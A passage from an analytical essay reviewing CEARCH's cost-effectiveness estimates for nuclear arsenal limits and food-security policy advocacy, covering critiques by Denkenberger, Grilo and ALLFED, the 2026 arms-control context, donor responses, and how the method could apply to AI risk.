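Denkenberger also argued, in favour of limitation, that multiplying three probabilities treats the governments' decisions as independent, when each government is more likely to agree if the others are willing. If their willingness were perfectly correlated, the chance that all three agree would equal the chance that the most reluctant one does, which is 0.1% for Russia. The table shows how much this matters, with the 48% restored in the last column.

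| Method | Chance of success | Multiple without the 48% | Multiple with the 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan's weighted arithmetic mean | 1.5% | 5,247× | 2,500× |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.006% | 21× | 10× |
| Geometric mean, Tan's weights | 0.00001% | 0.03× | 0.015× |
| Geometric mean, Tan's weights, perfect correlation | 0.16% | 560× | 270× |

Perfect correlation gives an upper bound, and independence gives a lower bound unless one government's cuts make another less willing to make its own. The truth probably lies between the last two rows, which differ by a factor of about 18,000. Denkenberger was right that the arithmetic mean hides Tan's pessimism. But the geometric mean carries over any error in the inside view, and treating the three decisions as independent is a large error.

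Denkenberger added that cuts by a single country would also reduce the damage. Under Tan's assumptions, an American cut to 350 would remove about a third of the warheads in a great-power war and a quarter of the total harm. A campaign costing the same USD 17.6 million would score about 600× if it had a 0.7% chance of achieving that. But Tan's 0.7% is the chance that the United States agrees if Russia and China do too, and the chance of it cutting alone is surely much lower. Any chance above about 0.011% would still meet CEARCH's threshold.

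### Whether harm rises in line with warheads

Tan assumed that a third as many warheads would do a third as much harm. Founders Pledge argues that harm rises faster than the size of the war, because only the largest wars threaten to wreck civilisation or cause mass starvation. If so, a limit would prevent more than 48% of the harm. But it could also prevent less, because attackers who aim at cities would probably hit the largest first, so the first few hundred warheads would do most of the damage. In October 2022, Tan himself assumed that attackers would hit the largest cities first when he estimated deaths from a Chinese attack.

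Either way, the effect on the result is modest. The limit prevents about 64% of the harm if harm rises with the square of the number of warheads, and about 30% if it rises with the square root. In Xia and colleagues' famine simulations, the number of people left without food rises almost linearly with the amount of soot. This somewhat supports Tan's assumption, at least if each warhead produces a similar amount of soot.

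The shape of the harm matters more for Founders Pledge's choice of what to fund. Founders Pledge doubts that arsenal cuts last, and Ruhl describes experts' theories about reducing nuclear risk as "untested and often untestable". The guide therefore favours neglected work on what happens after the first nuclear weapon explodes, such as crisis hotlines and ways to stop a small nuclear war from growing. That work does not depend on a three-way treaty, though its effects are just as hard to measure.

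### The price of weaker deterrence

Tan estimated that removing nuclear weapons would raise the chance of conventional war by 0.03% a year, or one extra war every 3,300 years. He used research by Sobek, Foster and Robison to compare countries that were exploring nuclear weapons with countries that had acquired them, and treated the difference in their risk of war as the effect of deterrence. He then multiplied that effect by six, for six pairs of nuclear rivals. The comparison is a weak basis for judging what restrains the United States, Russia and China, since most countries in it have much less to fight over and much weaker militaries.

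The error would hardly matter if Tan's estimate of nuclear deaths were right. His figures imply about 20 million expected deaths a year, so one extra war a century on the scale of the Second World War would cancel only about 4% of the benefit of abolition. But CEARCH's 2024 model puts expected famine deaths at 75,000 a year. Tan's average toll and Pinsent's probability of war imply roughly 100,000 direct deaths a year, which brings the total to about 175,000. One extra world war every 450 years would then cancel the entire benefit. That would raise the annual probability of a world war by 0.2 percentage points, only about seven times Tan's figure.

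A limit would weaken deterrence less than abolition would, and Tan thought 350 warheads were enough to deter an attack. That is less certain with three rival countries. James Scouras, a specialist in nuclear risk who reviewed Ruhl's guide, warned that forces able to deter one nuclear state would be inadequate against a coordinated attack by two. Under equal limits of 350, each country would face 700 warheads if the other two acted together.

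### Arms control in 2026

Tan's 17% is a success rate for years in which governments were negotiating, so it does not apply to a year like this one. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which have since passed. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and no negotiations are under way. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits.

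China's position has also changed since Tan proposed that it stop expanding its arsenal at about 350 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China now has about 620 and could pass 1,000 by 2030. A limit of 350 would now require it to scrap more than two-fifths of its arsenal. By Tan's method, a limit of 620 would prevent about 29% of the harm, and a limit of 1,000 only about 3%.

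Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) reports that Beijing resists a three-way treaty because the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads. Those totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. An equal limit would answer Beijing's objection but would require enormous cuts from the other two countries. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, so it would have to give up 92% of them. American politics is moving in the other direction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Targeting Project* (2026) notes that the expiry of New START has intensified calls for a larger American arsenal to deter Russia and China at once.

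The end of New START also suggests that a new limit might not last as long as Tan estimated. Tan derived the reversal rate of 2% a year from treaties that a government had abandoned, but treaties can also expire. If New START's fifteen years in force are typical, the reversal rate is nearer 7%, and the persistence of the benefit falls by almost two-thirds. Verification would also be harder, because the treaty's expiry ended a source of official data on American and Russian deployments, as Kristensen and Korda point out.

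Tan assumed that arsenals would stay the same size without advocacy, but SIPRI expects both American and Russian deployments to rise. Limits that prevented this growth would be worth more than Tan estimated. The low chance of success remains the main obstacle, and current funders have adapted to it. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* pays for proposals that officials could use when a political opportunity arises, unofficial talks between rival powers, and training for future government experts. A consortium that Longview helped to found awarded USD 5.4 million in its first round, from promising proposals totalling more than USD 68 million. Good projects are evidently short of money, but few of them are likely to resemble the campaign that Tan costed.

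### Why CEARCH dropped the work

In February 2023 Tan wrote that CEARCH would study arsenal limitation in more depth because it had met the 10× threshold. When Grilo asked about this in May 2025, Tan replied that CEARCH had lowered its priority about two years earlier. He could not remember exactly why, but he recalled doubts about tractability and a suspicion that the estimate would fall, perhaps by a couple of orders of magnitude, because even small changes in method moved it so much. CEARCH had come to see food-security policy as more promising.

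A fall of two orders of magnitude would still have left limitation at about 50×, or 25× with the missing 48%, which was enough for a second round of research under CEARCH's own rule. Tan's point about sensitivity is the better reason for stopping. Two more weeks of reading and interviews might have improved the guesses about each government, but were unlikely to establish how far one government's decision depends on the others'. The answer to that question alone could change the score by a factor of thousands.

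## The move to food-security policy, and the method's use on AI risk

In February 2023, Tan set food measures aside when comparing ways to reduce famine deaths because he guessed they would cost orders of magnitude more than arms control. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED and directs its research, replied under the *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* that nobody has to rebuild the food system in advance. He and his colleagues had estimated that a few hundred million dollars of research, development and planning would save lives for between USD 0.20 and USD 400 each. CEARCH later made its own estimates for testing a new food, which would cost about as much as Tan's arms-control campaign, and for lobbying governments about food, which would cost a small fraction of that.

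### A pilot study of one resilient food

Resilient foods are foods that people can produce when ordinary farming fails, such as seaweed, greenhouse crops, and sugar made from plant fibre. The techniques work, but nobody had run a pilot to find out what would slow production down if a country had to expand it in a hurry. Pinsent spent three weeks on reading and expert interviews to estimate what one such pilot would be worth. CEARCH put the cost at USD 23 million and the benefit at a 0.66% cut in famine deaths if an ASRS occurs, or about 16 million lives. A simplified version of the calculation has six factors:

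| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Burden of an ASRS | 98 billion DALYs |
| Share of the burden still ahead when the pilot is finished | 0.87 |
| Chance of an ASRS per year | 0.00025 |
| Reduction in the burden due to the pilot | 0.0066 |
| Persistence | 17 years |
| Cost | USD 23 million |

Multiplying the first five and dividing by the cost gives 0.104 DALYs per dollar, or 10,400 per USD 100,000. CEARCH rounds this to 10,000, which is 14× GiveWell.

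The 0.66% is the least reliable of these numbers. Pinsent allowed for several reasons why a government might never use the new food, including wrecked infrastructure, politics and economic collapse. He also tried to count only the difference the pilot would make. He had little data on any of this and relied on subjective discounts.

Pinsent then replaced most of the inputs with probability distributions and ran the calculation 3,000 times. In 53% of the runs the pilot was less cost-effective than GiveWell's charities, and in 18% it was at least ten times as cost-effective. The average of 14× therefore comes from a minority of runs with very large benefits. A donor who cares only about expected value can accept that. But Pinsent mostly chose the distributions by judgement and centred them on his original estimates, so the simulation shows how unsure he was but can't test whether those estimates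 were too high. Grilo thought Pinsent's 20% chance of nuclear winter after a large war was too high, and replacing it with his own 3.6% lowered the result to about 2.5×.

### Why Pinsent turned to policy

The pilot study assumed that resilient foods matter only in severe cooling, and that nuclear winter makes up nearly all of the threat. A commenter researching food losses from volcanic eruptions questioned the second assumption. Eruptions the size of Tambora's in 1815 can cool the planet by 2–3°C for five to ten years. A study by Puma and colleagues estimated that one could leave 1–3 billion people without food, though the commenter suspected this was too high. Pinsent agreed that such an eruption could cause a large famine, but he thought the cheaper remedy would be to cull livestock and give their feed to people.

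His July 2024 report takes that idea much further. He estimates the chance of at least 1°C of cooling over land at about 1 in 400 a year, ten times the figure in the pilot study. Nuclear war accounts for less than a tenth of that, and volcanoes for nearly all the rest. Nuclear cooling would do more damage than volcanic cooling, because war also wrecks the cooperation that a relief effort needs. But most of the expected harm now comes from events of 1–4°C.

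Pinsent's assumptions about the mildest of these, with 1–2.65°C of cooling, show why he cared so much about trade:

- an 80% chance that nobody starves;
- an 18% chance that international food trade stops and 3% of humanity dies;
- a 2% chance that trade stops, countries also fail to adapt, and 6% of humanity dies.

The average is about 0.6%, or nearly 50 million people, and all of those deaths follow a breakdown in trade. "Adapting" means rationing, wasting less and feeding people the crops that now go to animals. New foods add little because the world already grows enough. They would be decisive only if trade collapsed or the cooling were extreme, and Pinsent expected those conditions to make complicated new industries hard to build. In Grilo's reading of the model, resilient foods account for less than 1% of the deaths that a policy breakthrough would prevent.

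Pinsent had also considered lobbying the World Trade Organization, whose farm agreement limits government subsidies for domestic food stocks. Someone with long experience there told him that only India had reported exceeding its limit, and only for rice, and that a coalition of poorer countries had pushed for changes without success. The experts he consulted preferred lobbying individual governments, because national priorities usually override international agreements in a crisis.

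Some of them also suggested emphasizing food resilience in general rather than nuclear winter. Preparing for nuclear winter could make a government less reluctant to use its weapons, or look to its rivals like preparation for war. Plans for a global harvest failure from any cause carry much less of either risk.

### The value of a USD 1 million campaign

The campaign in Pinsent's estimate employs two people for five years at a total cost of about USD 1 million. Its aim is a significant policy breakthrough in one country, such as a national plan for a global food shortage, a thorough assessment of the risk, or public money for research on alternative foods. The figures that Grilo quotes from the model are enough to rebuild the result:

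**11.3 million DALYs a year × 25 years × 0.35% × 24.2% ≈ 240,000 DALYs**

The first number is the expected burden of cooling events in 2024, and the second is persistence. A breakthrough would remove 0.35% of the burden, and the campaign has a 24.2% chance of achieving one. Dividing by ten gives about 24,000 DALYs per USD 100,000, or around 30× GiveWell. CEARCH also expresses the benefit as 6,000 deaths averted, or about USD 170 per death averted, which is within Denkenberger's range.

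| | Food pilot | Policy campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Expected burden per year | 24.5 million DALYs | 11.3 million DALYs |
| Persistence | 17 years, less 13% for the delay | 25 years |
| Expected share of the burden removed | 0.66% | 0.085% |
| Cost | USD 23 million | USD 1 million |
| DALYs per USD 100,000 | 10,400 | 24,000 |

The campaign reduces the burden about an eighth as much as the pilot does, but costs less than a twentieth as much. Its advantage in cost-effectiveness depends on that low cost and on the assumption that two people can change a government's policy.

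That belief rests mostly on the answers of seven experts, which made up 77% of the weight in Pinsent's final figure. He asked them how likely such a campaign was to succeed, and their answers averaged 24%. This is better evidence than Tan had for arsenal limits, where he based the chance of success on old treaties and his own guesses about three rival governments. But the margin for error is much smaller than in Tan's published estimate, because if the chance of success fell from 24% to 0.7%, the campaign would be only as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities.

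Less evidence supports the 0.35%. CEARCH acknowledges that little is known about how much a policy breakthrough would change a country's response to a famine. The experts' 24% and the 0.35% also have to describe the same achievement. A risk assessment that officials file away is much easier to get than a response plan that they follow ten years later. If the experts had such an assessment in mind, multiplying their 24% by the benefit of the plan overstates the result. The experts also stressed that advocates need several years of funding to build relationships, so a donor who gave only the first USD 100,000 would probably buy less than a tenth of the benefit.

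### Grilo's estimate of 4×

Grilo reviewed the model before publication, and its result fell by about nine-tenths during that process. He agreed that policy advocacy was the best way to prepare for a global food shortage, but argued for three further cuts to the result. This went against the interests of a former client, since he has worked as a contractor for ALLFED, one of the organisations that would carry out the advocacy.

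| Step | Factor | Multiple of GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| CEARCH's estimate | | 32.9× |
| Fewer deaths in mild cooling | 0.505 | 16.6× |
| Shorter persistence | 0.736 | 12.2× |
| Remaining optimism | 1/3 | 4.1× |

For the first cut, Grilo tested Pinsent's death rates against the eruption of Tambora, which cooled farmland by about 1°C. He extrapolated that Pinsent's assumptions would have meant 27 million deaths, or 2.6% of humanity, in a world without today's food trade. Estimates of the deaths in Indonesia, where Tambora erupted, go no higher than 117,000, and about 65,000 people died in the famine and typhus that followed in Europe. Grilo attributed half of the European deaths to the eruption and multiplied that half by 14 to allow for malnutrition deaths not recorded as starvation, which still came to only 0.21% of Europeans. He cut the rate by another 95% because people are now much richer.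 His correction removes about four-fifths of the deaths at 1.5°C of cooling, about half at 3.8°C, and none at 8°C.

Pinsent welcomed the comparison and conceded that his estimate might be too high. But he pointed out that few people in 1815 ate imported food, while a wave of export bans today could be disastrous for some countries even in a normal year. He added that a famine that killed 1% of the world's population, spread across Asia and Africa, might have gone unnoticed at the time. Grilo replied that he had already allowed for missing records.

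Pinsent has the better argument on trade. In his model, nobody starves in mild cooling unless trade stops. Tambora suggests that a degree of cooling does limited damage where people eat local food, but it can't show what would happen to billions of people who now depend on imports. The result therefore depends heavily on Pinsent's 20% chance that trade stops after a degree or two of cooling, and neither of them tested that number.

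The second cut comes from how fast the world is becoming less vulnerable. Pinsent took the geometric mean of four trends: disease from nutritional deficiencies, undernourishment, grain production per person and extreme poverty. This gave an improvement of 1.76% a year. Grilo dropped undernourishment and grain, added deaths and illness from child and maternal malnutrition, and got 2.88%, which reduces persistence from 25 years to 18.4. His reason was that famine kills people who can't afford food. If prices tripled, someone living on USD 2.15 a day could buy only 83% of an adequate diet, even if they spent all their money on food.

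Pinsent answered that a world without extreme poverty could still run out of grain, and that richer countries probably depend more on trade. Many of the poorest people also farm in warm places, where they would be close to food and safe from frost. Both of them have a point, since a person can starve for lack of money or food. Their disagreement changes the result by only about a quarter.

The last cut is a guess, and it matters most. Grilo argued that people who work on a problem overestimate what money can do about it, and that Pinsent had consulted no one who doubted that such work could be more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities. Pinsent accepted that his experts were probably optimistic. But only two of the seven worked on food resilience, and their average estimate was 30%, not far above the group's 24%. The other five worked on global catastrophic risks, so they had some reason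 for optimism too. Pinsent doubted that GiveWell's staff knew enough about such a small field to give better estimates.

Grilo also noted that a grant for advocacy might free an organisation to spend its other money on research that Pinsent considered less valuable. Pinsent left this out of the estimate because it depends on who receives the grant.

Grilo's version comes to 12× before the final cut, just above CEARCH's threshold. The final cut brings the campaign well below that threshold, though it still beats GiveWell. Tan also warns that CEARCH's figures may be three times too high relative to GiveWell's. Correcting for this and applying Grilo's adjustments in full would count some of the same optimism twice.

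### ALLFED's defence of research

ALLFED objected to the order of priorities. It argued that Pinsent had counted only pilot plants and field tests as research, when much of the analysis behind his own report came from basic work on diets, crop yields, prices and trade. Governments that act before anyone has done this work might choose useless or harmful policies.

ALLFED also thought Pinsent had undervalued new foods in milder disasters. In a world without food trade, they could supply about 19% of humanity's calories. Since a 1% fall in output raises prices by around 7%, even a much smaller addition could keep food affordable for many people. ALLFED counts moving crops to more suitable land as a resilient food too, though the 19% excludes this. Part of the disagreement is therefore about labels, because Pinsent recommends changes to ordinary farming but classes them as adaptation.

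Pinsent replied that he was advising donors on where the next dollar should go, and that advocacy on such an uncertain subject had to be based on research like ALLFED's. He had concentrated on pilots because they were a likely next step if ALLFED received more money, and admitted that he had perhaps taken its theoretical work for granted. His ranking is reasonable if existing research is already good enough to tell a government what to do. It may well be good enough for export bans and animal feed, but a finance ministry that wants to know how much seaweed production would cost still needs the kind of pilot that CEARCH had rated at 14×.

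### What donors did

In early 2025 CEARCH finished evaluating proposals from ALLFED and other policy organisations, and recommended to some of its donors that they make grants. On 19 May 2025 Tan reported that there had been "no concrete interest so far" and that CEARCH had not moved any money in this area. He still recommended prioritising practical requests to governments on trade, crop relocation and redistribution, over new technology.

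Charity Entrepreneurship lists food policy among CEARCH's three most cost-effective ideas, alongside salt reduction and taxes on sugary drinks. The other two have attracted money. Besides the Philippine salt grant, Tan mentions USD 63,000 that he and five other donors gave for enforcing a sugary-drinks tax. Donors' general preference for health does not fully explain the difference, because CEARCH had offered the food projects to donors already inclined towards catastrophic risks. Tan gave no reason for their lack of interest.

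CEARCH does not appear to have announced a grant for food policy since then. Independent advice on catastrophic risks has also been scarce. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, approached eight potential evaluators in this field for 2026, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for assessment, with results planned for December. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which Giving What We Can has removed from its platform.

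### AI risk

CEARCH appears to have published no estimate of the cost-effectiveness of work on AI risk or AI policy. The Effective Altruism Forum's page about CEARCH, which lists posts up to January 2026, includes no such report. Tan has said that CEARCH's research covers long-term risks as well as global health, so AI risk is within its scope. But without a published estimate, his views on how to fill in the formula for AI, and on whether to reuse any of the nuclear estimates, have to be inferred from scattered remarks.

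In its launch post of October 2022, CEARCH counted AI risk, along with global health and animal welfare, among the big causes that effective altruism had adopted by "historical happenstance". One commenter argued instead that donors choose causes according to the evidence they require. Those who want randomised trials choose GiveWell's charities, while those willing to fund a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction, with almost no feedback on whether it worked, choose AI because many of them consider it the likeliest and most neglected threat of that kind. This explains why AI stayed a priority, whatever first drew attention to it. It also suggests that ranking causes by expected DALYs would not settle the choice between them for donors who disagree about evidence.

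Tan left AI out of the extinction discount for arsenal limits because forecasts of its danger were too imprecise. This amounts to setting the risk at zero. Yet he included a rough guess for the risk of nuclear extinction, which he put at a tenth of the chance of nuclear war.

The omission matters little for arsenal limits unless the risk is large. With a constant population, adding a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from AI would lower persistence from about 39 years to 38, because the 2% chance that countries rebuild their arsenals is much larger. Adding 1% would lower it to 28. Tan's earlier estimate for abolition was much more sensitive to this risk, because it assumed that disarmament would almost never be reversed. A 1% chance would have cut its persistence from more than 370 years to about 80.

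In February 2023, Tan wrote that the expected harm from nuclear war was very high compared with other long-term risks, whose yearly probabilities he considered low, though he did not mention AI by name. In May 2025, after describing the lack of interest in food projects, he wrote that nuclear risk was "definitely more neglected" within effective altruism than AI or biological risks. He was comparing the attention and money each risk receives, which does not imply that a dollar does more good on nuclear risk than on AI.

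CEARCH came closest to judging AI work when it studied the funding of effective altruism organisations. One of these was 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that steers many people towards work on AI. Tan objected that its measure of impact depends above all on how valuable one thinks each cause is. Someone who doubts that advanced AI is near, or who fears that sending people into AI companies makes matters worse, could consider the value zero or strongly negative. CEARCH left donors to judge for themselves whether such careers increase the danger.

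That question would be hard to fit into CEARCH's method. Tan's disputes over nuclear lobbying were mostly about how small the chance of success was, and the geometric mean can combine positive estimates even when they differ by a factor of millions. But because it works only with positive numbers, it cannot combine an estimate that a programme reduces the risk with an estimate that the programme increases it. CEARCH would have to estimate the chance and size of each outcome separately and subtract the expected harm from the expected benefit.
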